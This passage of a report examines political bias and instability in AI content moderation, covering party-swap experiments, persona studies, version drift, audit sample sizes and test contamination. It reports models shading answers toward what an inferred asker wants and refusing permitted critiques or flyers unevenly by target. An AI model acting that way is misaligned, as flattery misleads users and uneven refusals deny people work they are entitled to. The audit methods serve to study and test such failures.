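That is a slant, since no fair reading of a rule on hateful comments makes the same adjective more hateful when it is applied to Democrats. But the system was a classifier trained on a fixed set of categories, with no way to apply a policy supplied by the platform, and OpenAI has since replaced it. The result therefore shows that such a slant can occur, but it gives no estimate for current models.

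In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers swapped party names more carefully, but on a task further from moderation. They asked four models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 3.1, to label the stance on immigration in 200 statements from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. Each model saw every statement in five versions. One named no party, and the others attributed the statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the centre-right People's Party or the far-right Freedom Party.

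Compared with naming no party, naming the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to give a "positive" label, and naming the Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to give a "negative" one. The models' labels were fairly consistent over ten runs, so random variation does not explain the shifts. In the original experiment, only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party affected the labels given by ten human coders, whereas the names of the two centrist parties also affected the models' labels. In a directly comparable analysis, naming the Greens raised the chance of a "positive" label by 22 points among the human coders and by about 46 among the models.

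Using the party's name is sometimes reasonable in this task. In one of the statements, the Freedom Party calls for "a modern and objective immigration policy". The phrase could mean almost anything, but a reader who knows which party wrote it has good reason to expect restrictions. A moderator applying the invented rule has no such reason to consider the party, because an insult degrades people equally whichever party its author supports. The experiment therefore shows that a party's name can change a model's label for identical words, but not that it would change a decision about whether those words break a rule.

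The swap also changed how closely GPT-4o agreed with the human coders. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.68 for statements attributed to the Social Democrats and 0.37 for statements attributed to the Freedom Party.

Other researchers have varied the author's name or nationality. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), models judged identical posts on X under the names of different Spanish party leaders. Except on corruption, support for a post fell when it carried a rival's name and changed little when it carried the closest leader's. However, the models were playing fictional voters and rating their support for the message, not applying a content policy. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment by Germani and Spitale in which four AI systems agreed less with policy statements attributed to "a person from China". In one example, agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's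 independence fell from 85% to zero. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to side with the Chinese government, so it may have been judging whether the statement fitted its supposed author. A moderation model that saw authors' profiles might make a similar inference, which a platform could prevent by leaving the profile out of the prompt unless the rule requires it.

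Huff and Lucas found that language models are quicker to call an invented attack terrorism if the attacker is a Muslim or on the right than if the attacker is a Christian or on the left, according to *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Many platforms ban praise of terrorism, so a model with this tendency might remove posts that defend one attacker and keep similar posts about another. The finding doesn't show that this happens, because it covers only how models label the attacks.

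Real posts offer a weaker check, because they differ in more than party. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares labels on German TikTok comments, grouped by the party whose video each comment responded to. All four sets of model labels showed a higher rate of anti-immigrant comments on videos from the centre-right CDU/CSU than on those from the far-right AfD. Labels from crowd workers on 5,000 comments showed roughly the same rate for every party, between 19% and 26%. The models may have mistaken discussion of migration for hostility to migrants, since CDU/CSU videos often dealt with migration policy. When the researchers changed the prompt to split the question into two steps, the models' rate fell by 7 to 10 points for every party, but the order of the parties stayed the same.

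Matched cases from opposing political sides can also turn up by accident. In March 2026, OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns* (2026) recorded that ChatGPT had warned users about links to WinRed, a Republican fundraising site, but not about links to its Democratic counterpart, ActBlue. OpenAI blamed a technical glitch. One pair of sites cannot show a general political lean, and a safety warning about a link is not a decision under a content policy. Still, a glitch harms the users it disadvantages as much as deliberate bias would, and a routine swap test could have found this one first.

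### Models told to take a political side

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of politics in moderation labels, gave six open models political views by telling them to judge posts from the perspective of a persona, a one-line description of a fictional person. The study started from a public collection of 200,000 machine-written personas. Each model answered the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 statements, once for every persona, and the answers placed the persona on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

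The researchers then chose 400 extreme personas for each model, 100 from each corner of the compass. They scored a persona by its distance from the centre and by how evenly it was extreme on the two axes:

$$S = 0.6\,\hat{E} + 0.4\,(1 - \hat{A}).$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is the distance from the centre and $\hat{A}$ the distance from the corner's diagonal, each divided by the largest value in that corner. The test on political posts used a separate selection of the 200 personas furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right.

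A persona's political position came from how the model answered a questionnaire in character, so the persona's description could be barely political. The libertarian-left examples include both a socialist critic of free trade and a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball. The labels "left" and "right" may therefore not match how real people of those descriptions would vote.

The material came from three datasets. One was a sample of 10,000 texts, some of them hateful towards groups defined by race, religion, sex or sexuality, and another was a set of 458 Facebook memes. The only political dataset contained 688 Reddit posts, all labelled hateful by its annotators, that attacked groups such as liberals, communists, Republicans and conservatives. The model was told to say whether the persona would consider each item hate speech, reflecting the persona's likely values and biases, and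 was given no platform policy.

Personas hardly changed average accuracy on the general texts. Llama-3.1-70B scored 78.0% without a persona and 78.3% with one, and Qwen2.5-32B went from 80.8% to 81.3%. Most results on memes were similar, though one small model dropped from 63.8% to 57.3%. But the personas differed in how often they flagged texts as hateful. Llama-3.1-70B flagged 36.7% of texts with a libertarian-left persona and 31.5% with an authoritarian-right one. With the libertarian-left persona, it caught more of the hateful texts, but a slightly larger share of its flags were wrong.

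The personas disagreed much more about the political posts than about the general texts. Within Llama-3.1-70B, the average kappa on political posts was 0.58 for two personas from the same side and 0.41 for two from opposite sides, compared with 0.88 and 0.84 on the general texts. Leaving out the 25 posts on which every persona gave the same answer lowers the political figures to 0.56 and 0.39. Even personas on the same side often disagreed, so much of the variation came from the individual descriptions rather than ideology.

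Llama-3.1-70B also tended to defend the persona's own side. It flagged the following shares of the posts about each group:

| Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70% | 51% |
| Democrats | 65% | 49% |
| Left-wingers | 61% | 41% |
| Republicans | 56% | 68% |
| Conservatives | 54% | 62% |
| Right-wingers | 63% | 76% |

Qwen2.5-32B showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. In the smallest text model, Llama-3.1-8B, left-wing personas instead flagged more posts whichever side was the target. Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models take on an ideology more fully, although they compared only three text models from two families.

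These posts were not matched pairs, so the insults to Republicans may be milder or cruder than the insults to Democrats. The fair comparison is across each row, where both groups of personas judged the same posts. The set also contained no permitted posts, so every extra flag counted as correct, and the test could not show whether a persona would wrongly remove ordinary criticism of its own side.

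Above all, the experiment cannot reveal a default slant. The models were partisan because the researchers told them to be, and the political posts have no neutral baseline because the researchers published scores without a persona only for the general texts and the memes. In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, who led the team, said the results showed an underlying risk that language models will lean towards certain perspectives when they identify hateful comments. That warning is fair for models with political personas, but the experiment provides little evidence about a model that receives only a policy and a post.

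In practice, a platform's engineers might unintentionally give the model a political position by adding a line to the prompt that tells it to judge posts as a concerned parent or a small-business owner would. An accuracy test on general posts would probably not reveal the change.

Training can also give a model a political lean. *SubData* (2024) summarises how researchers in 2023 deliberately gave models extra training on partisan text, without assigning them personas. The left-leaning models then flagged more content aimed at minority groups as hate speech than the right-leaning ones did. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* reports that moderation products from different vendors also treat target groups unevenly.

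### The politics of the person asking

Far more research covers what models say about politics than how they label political posts. This research usually places the models left of centre. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, showed that a model's position depends on who seems to be asking. They asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, questions from the Political Compass Test and Pew Research Center surveys, and collected 30,990 answers. In some runs the question began with a statement such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view".

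On 500 questions that divide American voters, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time when the asker gave no identity. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the asker identified as a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat. By the study's main measure, the shift to the right was eight times the shift to the left. Part of that imbalance arises because the models' answers were already closer to Democrats' on about three questions in four, which left little room to move further left.

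The researchers also asked the models which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity was not stated, the models named the answer favoured by Democrats 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that an ordinary audit question is not neutral, because the models appear to treat it as coming from an academic with left-leaning expectations. They accept that the models lean left when asked such questions, but do not accept that this lean is fixed.

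A model can favour gun control and still correctly keep a post opposing it, just as a human moderator can. But a moderation prompt also implies an asker, so describing the platform as a home for conservatives or progressives might shift the model's labels. Platforms could easily adapt Törnberg and Schimmel's method to test this, by putting each description above the same rule and the same matched pairs and counting the labels that change. They should also test with their full working prompt, because a bare question may produce a lean that the working prompt does not, or miss one that it does.

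### Who wins the argument

Debates are a little closer to moderation, because the model has to judge what somebody else wrote. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 debates from Debate.org as conversations with a language model. They tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families and used other models to record whether each reply accepted the user's argument.

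By the end of the conversation, the models had accepted the arguments of 39.0% of left-wing users, 15.5% of right-wing users and 3.3% of radical-right users. The groups had chosen different topics and differed in how skillfully they argued. After adjusting for what they could measure, the researchers estimated the gap between left and right at 7.6 percentage points.

The models preferred progressive positions, but this does not fully explain why they favored left-wing users. To separate the two effects, the team generated users of every political orientation who defended both sides of each question. A left-wing user might oppose a tax because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user might oppose the same tax as state overreach. When both defended the same position, the models were 13.6 points more likely to accept the left-wing user's argument. This preference persisted when two opponents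 argued in the same conversation, so the models were not merely agreeing with whoever spoke last.

The two users gave different reasons, so these were not strictly matched pairs. Human checkers looked for arguments of comparable quality, but a model may still have found one reason better than the other. Rejecting an argument is also different from removing it, because a moderator has to leave up many unconvincing arguments.

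The finding would matter most in appeals. If a platform used a model to consider users' objections to removals, users would be trying to persuade it, much as in these debates. A model more easily persuaded by left-wing arguments might restore more left-wing posts, even if it had removed both sides' posts evenly. The platform could test for this by submitting equally strong appeals from each side against the same decision.

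Elbouanani and colleagues also found that the preference was easy to change. They trained copies of one model on matching political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia with a more right-leaning selection of content and sources. The gap in favour of left-wing users was 13.1 points after Wikipedia training and −1.2 points after Grokipedia training. For a larger model, the gap went from 8.6 points to almost zero. One model's political lean is therefore weak evidence about the lean of a model trained on different data.

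### Refusals to criticise governments

For its July 2026 study, the Oversight Board varied the target of requests to write protest flyers and satirical poems. In March, it gave ten models from six companies requests about leaders and governments in ten jurisdictions. Five of these jurisdictions, including Thailand and Saudi Arabia, actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the other five, including Britain and Chile, do not. The models refused 34% of requests about jurisdictions that enforce such laws and 14% of requests about the others.

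The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive jurisdictions | Refused, restrictive jurisdictions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping, but wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. Other requests showed no such gap. The models refused to give a yes-or-no opinion on an authority 41% of the time for both groups, and refused nearly all requests for material that referred to violence.

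People can be imprisoned for handing out a flyer against the king of Thailand, but not for handing out one against the king of Britain. A model might therefore refuse a request for the Thai flyer to protect the user, although the Board sent every request from Australia, where Thai law does not apply. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be the training data, later training or deliberate restrictions.

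*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses more closely matched pairs of requests, which differ only in the country and its place names. Refusals by Chinese-developed models depended on whether the request concerned China or a foreign country. This pattern was not apparent from overall refusal rates, which showed no statistically significant political difference between Chinese and American models.

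Both studies examine models' refusals to write text, but a model that won't draft a flyer may still correctly label one as permitted. They also compare countries rather than parties within a country. Based on these studies, a global platform could also test whether a model judges the same harsh post alike when it names the Thai king and when it names the British king.

The Oversight Board used a version of CoPE, with written criteria for each kind of request, to sort 13,524 replies into refusals and compliance. Its labels matched the human reviewers' on 97% of a test sample of 390, and the errors showed no significant pattern by jurisdiction or target. This is a small, encouraging piece of evidence about labelling, but spotting a refusal is much easier than judging a contested post, and about a dozen errors are too few to rule out a modest bias.

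### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Developers can also train for consistency directly. Phan and colleagues built 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on opposite sides of American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Obama and Reagan. They asked models to argue for and against each topic. GPT-5.5, for example, wrote a long critique when asked to attack Christianity, but declined to do the same for Islam and offered a narrower critique instead.

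Two scores describe the results. For sentiment consistency, a second model rates how similarly the first frames the two topics, checking for 38 techniques such as selective caveats. Helpfulness consistency, despite its name, is the average helpfulness of the individual answers, so a model that helped one side fully and the other not at all would score the same as one that half-helped both.

Each score has a loophole. A model that hedges about everything is balanced but useless, and one that argues eagerly for whatever the user requests is helpful but slanted. The training therefore rewards both qualities. On the prompts about framing, it multiplies a reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness:

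$$r = r_{\text{balance}} \times r_{\text{help}}.$$

An answer with no useful content earns nothing however balanced it is, because its second factor is zero. With about 1,000 training prompts, the method improved Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, beyond the larger models in the comparison:

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
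| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The trained model also improved from 82% to 98% on a separate test that Anthropic researchers designed to check whether a model helps both sides of a dispute or declines both. GPT-5.5 scored 90%. Instructions alone achieved less. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published prompt on even-handedness, the framing became more balanced but the answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

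The training defines balance as the midpoint between a left-leaning and a right-leaning sample answer, both written by a model. If one sample is more extreme than the other, the trained model will learn an off-centre midpoint. A model also did the scoring during training, and a different model did it in the final test. The topics are American or Western, and every test is a single question and answer.

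Phan and colleagues trained and tested a model on written answers, so their results don't show whether the same model would label matched posts more evenly. A developer could adapt the method by rewarding a moderation model for giving matched posts the same label, and multiplying that reward by another for correctly labelling clear violations and clearly permitted posts. Without the second reward, a model could get the maximum score by permitting every post. The developer would also have to exclude unfair swaps, because a model trained on them would learn to disregard facts that are relevant under the policy.

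A platform that rents its model and cannot retrain it could run the swap on each political post before acting on it. Software would create the twin and have the model label both. The platform would apply the label if the two matched and send the post to a human reviewer if they differed. At the flip rate in the first table, reviewers would receive 60 of every 1,000 such posts. Labeling the twins would also double the computing cost. Posts without a fair twin would need another check.

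Hiding the party's name from the model would take less work and ensure the same decision on the two cancer posts, but many posts reveal their political side in other ways. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* notes that a post can still reveal its author after names are removed. A model that recognised the party from a slogan or policy could judge such posts as unevenly as before.

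## Whether decisions hold across models and versions

A platform that tests its model on matched pairs and reworded policies learns how that model behaved at the time of the test. The results may not hold for another company's model, or for the same model after its provider updates it.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million constructed sentences. Each hostile sentence combined "all" or "some", one of 125 groups and one of about 55 phrases, such as "are a plague on society". Most also ended with a call to act, such as "and they need to be wiped out". The groups included Democrats, Republicans and "woke people" as well as races, religions and occupations. Every phrase appeared with every group, so any difference between a system's average scores for two groups comes from the groups' names.

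Three of the systems only score text: OpenAI's moderation classifier, Mistral's moderation classifier, and Google's Perspective API, which many websites have used to measure how toxic a comment is. The other four were general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's classifier. Scores varied least for groups defined by sexual orientation (a standard deviation of 0.19) and most for those defined by education or interests (0.31). Ideological groups were near the top of that range, at 0.28.

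These are the average scores that six of the systems gave to the same hostile phrases about two groups:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral's classifier | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Perspective API | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 0.42 | 0.81 |

OpenAI's classifier scored the phrases almost twice as high when they were about Christians, while Mistral's scored the groups about the same. Either result could be right, depending on the policy. Meta's policy, for example, protects religious groups but not political ones.

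The systems had no shared policy to follow. The four general models got a short prompt that asked them to rate each text for hate speech but didn't define the term, and the other three applied their own built-in categories. The study therefore shows how much the systems' default standards for hate speech differ. Their decisions would probably differ less under one platform's rule.

A shared definition might not make models agree, though. In a trial on 1,000 sentences, Fasching and Lelkes used ten prompts that varied in length, detail and how they defined hate speech. Each general model gave nearly the same answers under all ten, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. Gemma and Qwen also labelled some posts differently when both had Bluesky's full policy.

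The systems differed most over positive sentences that contained slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people". For slurs against Black people, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.86 to nearly 1, depending on the slur, while those of OpenAI's classifier ranged from 0.02 to 0.14. Praise for "alt-right members" scored 0.96 with Mistral's classifier and zero with GPT-4o. A platform can reasonably ban slurs wherever they appear or ban only attacks, but if its policy doesn't say which, it may end up enforcing a different rule when it changes suppliers.

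The classifiers' thresholds differ too. The researchers inferred from the results that OpenAI's classifier flags a text at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, so a sentence that scored 0.5 on both would get opposite labels. Some of the gaps between average scores may exist only because the classifiers use the scale differently.

Newer models have superseded all four general models, so these figures are not estimates for current systems. The figures still matter because platforms seldom disclose which system they use. Fasching told the Annenberg School for Communication that it was "highly likely" that Facebook, Instagram and X were using such systems or seriously considering them.

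### When a provider changes the model

The system a platform uses can change even if the platform keeps the same supplier. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. "Version drift" occurs when a provider keeps a model but changes how it serves it, for example by altering its infrastructure, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its Fable 5 model with the same weights and a new safety filter. "Product drift" occurs when the provider replaces or withdraws the model. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, while the old name continued to work.

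Model replacements usually have a published date, so a platform can test the new model before it switches. Changes to how a model is served often have no published date. OpenAI's documentation says that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and can alter a model's output. A customer may learn of a particular change only by noticing different results.

To measure such changes, Facchini asked models to act as venture capital investors and varied only the founder's name and university. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, available under the same dated name in September 2025 and September 2026, made 5,400 decisions each time from byte-identical prompts. The average bonus for founders from elite universities fell from about €17,000 to €13,000, and a bonus for founders with French names disappeared. As a group, the nine effects measured changed by more than chance would easily explain (p =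 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. Another run five weeks later showed no detectable change, which makes ordinary variation between runs a less likely explanation.

GPT-4.1 chose to invest every time in both years, so a record of only its yes-or-no decisions would have shown no change. A moderation model's scores could drift in the same way without changing any labels until posts crossed the removal threshold. Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed how it served the model or replaced it.

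Replacing a model can also move a bias to a decision that an old test doesn't measure. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities about €30,000 more than the others. Its 2026 successor narrowed that gap to €9,000, but it was 33 percentage points more likely to fund founders from elite universities than other founders, compared with 7 points for the 2025 model. In moderation, a new model might remove the two parties' posts equally often but send far more of one party's posts to human review, and a test that counted only removals would not detect the difference.

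Customers have little protection against either kind of change. Facchini read the documentation and contracts of six providers and found none that guaranteed a stable model. OpenAI and Mistral both state a notice period of six months for retiring generally available models, but each gave three months' notice for its model in the study. The Mistral model was the version of Mistral Large that Fasching and Lelkes had tested. A platform that runs an open-weight model on its own machines avoids the problem, because nobody else can change the model.

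Perspective API will shut down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and its operators will not offer direct support for migrating to another tool. Platforms that rely on it cannot simply reuse their thresholds in a new system. With a threshold of 0.7, the average hostile sentence in Fasching and Lelkes's data would stay up under Perspective but come down under Mistral's classifier. To keep enforcement about as strict as before, a platform would have to set a new threshold while it can still run both systems on the same posts. Researchers will also be unable to repeat any study that used Perspective.

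### Repeated checks on OpenAI and DeepSeek

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) introduces AI Watchman, a system for catching changes in moderation as they happen. It uses fixed copies of 3,121 Wikipedia pages covering 421 social issues, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of topics. Every two weeks, the system asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page and recorded when they refused. It also sent the pages to OpenAI's moderation classifier every week.

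Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's rate for abortion pages rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% soon afterwards. OpenAI had announced no change on abortion. Dai and colleagues note that Texas was passing a law on abortion medication that week, but they acknowledge that any link is speculation.

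The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because each topic had only about ten pages. The rise for Israel came from about four pages, and GPT-5's rise for abortion came from two. To check that the abortion result was not due to chance, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 several pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks.

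That page shows how unreliable single runs can be. If a model refuses a page 75% of the time, two single runs will give different results

$$2 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 = 37.5\%$$

of the time, even if nothing about the model has changed. Taking the majority of five runs on each date would cut this to about 19%.

Most of the audit measures refusals to repeat text, not labelling decisions. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the text's length as a reason, which would matter little for a short post. The moderation classifier is the only system in the audit that labels content, and its results stayed the same between OpenAI's published updates. That stability is mildly reassuring, although the classifier applies OpenAI's fixed categories and not a policy supplied by a platform. Its results were also sometimes wrong despite being stable. For example, it flagged a page about Joe Biden's family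 that described the car accident in which his first wife and daughter died.

### Three generations of open models

Owning a copy of a model prevents unannounced changes, but a platform will eventually want a better model. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three successive generations of four lines of small open models (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), all with at most 12 billion parameters. They ran five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety on each model, using the same 200 questions per test and three versions of the prompt.

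Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one model generation to the next. The researchers estimate that sampling noise alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. Nearly half the changes were for the worse. On a test of social bias, Qwen's score rose from 41% to 65% and then fell to 43%.

The test nearest to moderation used ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements, with 100 of each:

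| Model line | First generation | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 47.3% | 56.8% | 69.8% |
| Qwen | 71.3% | 66.0% | 61.7% |
| Mistral | 68.2% | 63.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemma | 62.7% | 68.3% | 69.8% |

The average change here was 6.4 points. Qwen got worse with each generation, so a platform that upgraded automatically would have lost almost 10 points of accuracy. Mistral's first and third generations differ by only 1.3 points, but they may disagree on many individual statements, which would be another case of predictive multiplicity. Fan and colleagues did not keep the answers to individual questions, so they could not check this.

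Neither this audit nor AI Watchman gave the models a platform's written policy, and Facchini's experiment was about investment. A direct test would keep the policy and the set of political posts fixed and change only the model. A platform can run this test itself and has good reason to do so before every model upgrade.

### The chat window and the programming interface

The same model can also behave differently depending on how people access it. For *Dual Standards* (2026), Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions and statements to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025, through both the public chat websites and the programming interface (API) that other software uses. Two human raters and two language models then judged which answer in each pair was more "moderated", meaning more guarded or closer to a refusal.

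| Judge | Gemini: website more guarded | Gemini: API more guarded | ChatGPT: website more guarded | ChatGPT: API more guarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All the judges found the websites more guarded, but they differed widely over how often. Chance could explain the human raters' and GPT-4o's results under McNemar's test (p ≈ 0.08 for GPT-4o's judgements of Gemini, and higher for the rest). Only Claude Haiku's judgements show a clear gap between the two interfaces, and its judgements of ChatGPT seldom matched the human raters'. Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the interfaces apply systematically different policies, but the human ratings don't support a claim that strong.

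The study examined the tone and content of answers, so it does not establish that the website and the API would label a post differently. But policy staff may test a draft rule by pasting posts into a chat window, while the live system uses the API, possibly with different settings. The researchers found that ChatGPT's answers were about twice as long on the website as through the API, which suggests that the settings do differ. A platform should therefore test draft rules through the same route, and with the same settings, as its live system.

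### Fixing the version and keeping records

The simplest precaution is to request a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to a newer one. This prevents many unexpected changes, but Facchini's GPT-4.1 was a dated version and its behaviour still changed. Anthropic makes the firmest promise that its dated versions will stay the same, but that promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Dated versions also expire, and OpenAI will shut down the GPT-4.1 version on 14 January 2027.

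A platform therefore also needs a fixed set of posts to relabel whenever something changes. Facchini recommends running a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the technical identifier returned with an answer. Some changes come without notice, so the platform should also relabel the set on a regular schedule. A set of 100 posts might contain 30 clear violations, 30 clearly permitted posts and 20 matched pairs of contested ones. Randomly chosen posts would be a poor choice because only about three in 100 would break any rule.

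The platform should decide before the test how much change it will accept. It might hold back a new version if more than one of the 60 clear posts changes label, or if the version newly removes at least six more posts than it newly allows. If staff set the limits after seeing the results, they will be tempted to excuse a model they already want to use. Contested posts need a different response, because the new label may be no worse than the old one. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, consider language models ill-suited to categories on which experts meaningfully disagree. They recommend that researchers either avoid the models in such cases or treat their labels only as advice, under strict human oversight. A platform can take the second option by having people decide each contested post whose label changes.

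Each live decision should also leave a record of the policy version, full prompt, model requested, model that answered, settings, score and label. Facchini's 2025 run shows why. The software did not store the name of the model that answered, and a year later OpenAI's usage history no longer reached back that far, so only the original code showed which model the software had requested. The saved prompts were more useful because they ruled out a change in wording. Such records would let a platform's staff find every post that a faulty version had removed, including those whose authors never appealed.

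### How large a change 100 posts can reveal

Suppose a new version removes some posts that the old one kept and makes no changes in the other direction. If flips were equally likely to go either way, the chance that all $k$ of them would go the same way is

$$p = 2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

Five flips in one direction give p ≈ 0.06 and six give p ≈ 0.03, so the platform needs at least six before it can call the shift more than chance at the usual 5% level. The number of flips in a given set also depends on luck:

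| True increase in removals | Chance that 100 posts produce at least six flips |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 2% |
| 4 points | 21% |
| 6 points | 56% |
| 8 points | 82% |
| 10 points | 94% |

A test on 100 posts can reliably detect a shift of about eight percentage points, the average change that Fan and colleagues found between model generations. It will usually miss a shift of two points, which would mean 20,000 extra removals for every million similar posts. If the model's answers also vary between reruns, some flips will go the other way, and the shift must be larger to be detected reliably. With a rerun flip rate of 4%, it would need to be about 11 points.

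Changes that affect one party are even harder to detect. With 50 posts about each party, a change would be reliably detectable only if the model became about 16 points stricter on one party's posts. The 20 matched pairs would be less sensitive still, because at least six would have to split in the same direction. At the 6% flip rate in the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, only about one of the 20 would split.

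A model can also pass this test by chance. If none of the 100 labels changes, the true flip rate could still be as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would produce no flips in about one test out of 20.

As a rule of thumb, detecting a one-way shift of size $\delta$ about four times out of five takes

$$n \approx \frac{8}{\delta}$$

posts, or 400 for a shift of two points and 800 for one point. Counting flips requires no reference labels, so the extra posts cost little more than the computing time. A platform could use 100 posts for frequent checks that catch large failures, and several thousand, including at least 1,000 matched pairs, before it lets a new version decide political posts.

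## How to test consistency when models may have seen the test

A test of consistency assumes that the model works out each label from the policy and the post. If the training data included the test posts or their labels, the model may recall the labels instead. If the data included the policy, the model may recall how the platform usually applies it. Researchers call this overlap between training data and test material "contamination".

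### Leaked posts and leaked policies

*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes input contamination, where the training data contain only the test text, from input-and-label contamination, where they also contain the answer. A website in the training data might include the post "Republicans are a cancer on this country" without showing how anyone labelled it. But if the training data include a dataset that lists the post next to the word "hateful", the model can reproduce that label without applying the policy.

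Policies also end up in training data because platforms publish their rules, the Oversight Board publishes its rulings on Meta's decisions, and journalists quote both. A model that receives Meta's rule in a prompt might match Meta's moderators by reproducing their practice from memory rather than by applying the rule, and nobody would notice until Meta changed the rule. Testers can use Meta's revisions to check for this, because its old hate speech rule listed comparisons to disease as violations and the current one does not. A tester could give the model the current text and a post that calls a religious group a cancer, then ask which line the post breaks. A model that cites a ban on disease comparisons is reproducing the old rule or making one up.

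A model that has seen a policy before may also recall the labels that went with it. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes training a small model on many hate speech datasets. It warns that if a dataset's guidelines always appear in the same words, the model will learn to use them to identify the dataset, and it suggests paraphrasing them.

### Evidence from moderation datasets

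Most of the datasets in that study came from Twitter and other public social media, and its authors consider it "highly likely" that language models have read the texts but find it harder to tell whether models have also read the labels. Political material is exposed too, since one of the datasets is a publicly downloadable set of tweets about the 2020 US election.

Datasets also overlap in ways their users may not expect. *HateModerate* (2023), which tests hate speech detectors against Facebook's published rules, drew examples from the DynaHate collection. Its researchers found that part of DynaHate came from two older tweet collections on which one of the detectors had trained, so they kept only the examples that DynaHate's makers had newly created. They could not run the same check on OpenAI's and Google's detectors because neither company had released its training data.

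Lower performance on new test items than on old ones is another warning sign that a model has seen the test. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on newly written prompts compared with public ones, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. But the new prompts may have been harder.

High agreement with public labels is ambiguous for the same reason. To check its own labels, *Safety-Flag* had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from public datasets without seeing the existing labels. Their kappas with those labels were 0.89 and 0.87, which may mean that the labels are clear enough for any careful reader to reproduce or that the models remembered some of them.

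### How to detect contamination

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test items. OpenAI's researchers did this for GPT-3 in 2020, and counted an item as contaminated if it shared a run of 13 words with the training text. That works badly for short posts. "Republicans are a cancer on this country" has only seven words, so the check would miss it however often it appeared in the training data. Searching for much shorter runs would match ordinary phrases by accident.

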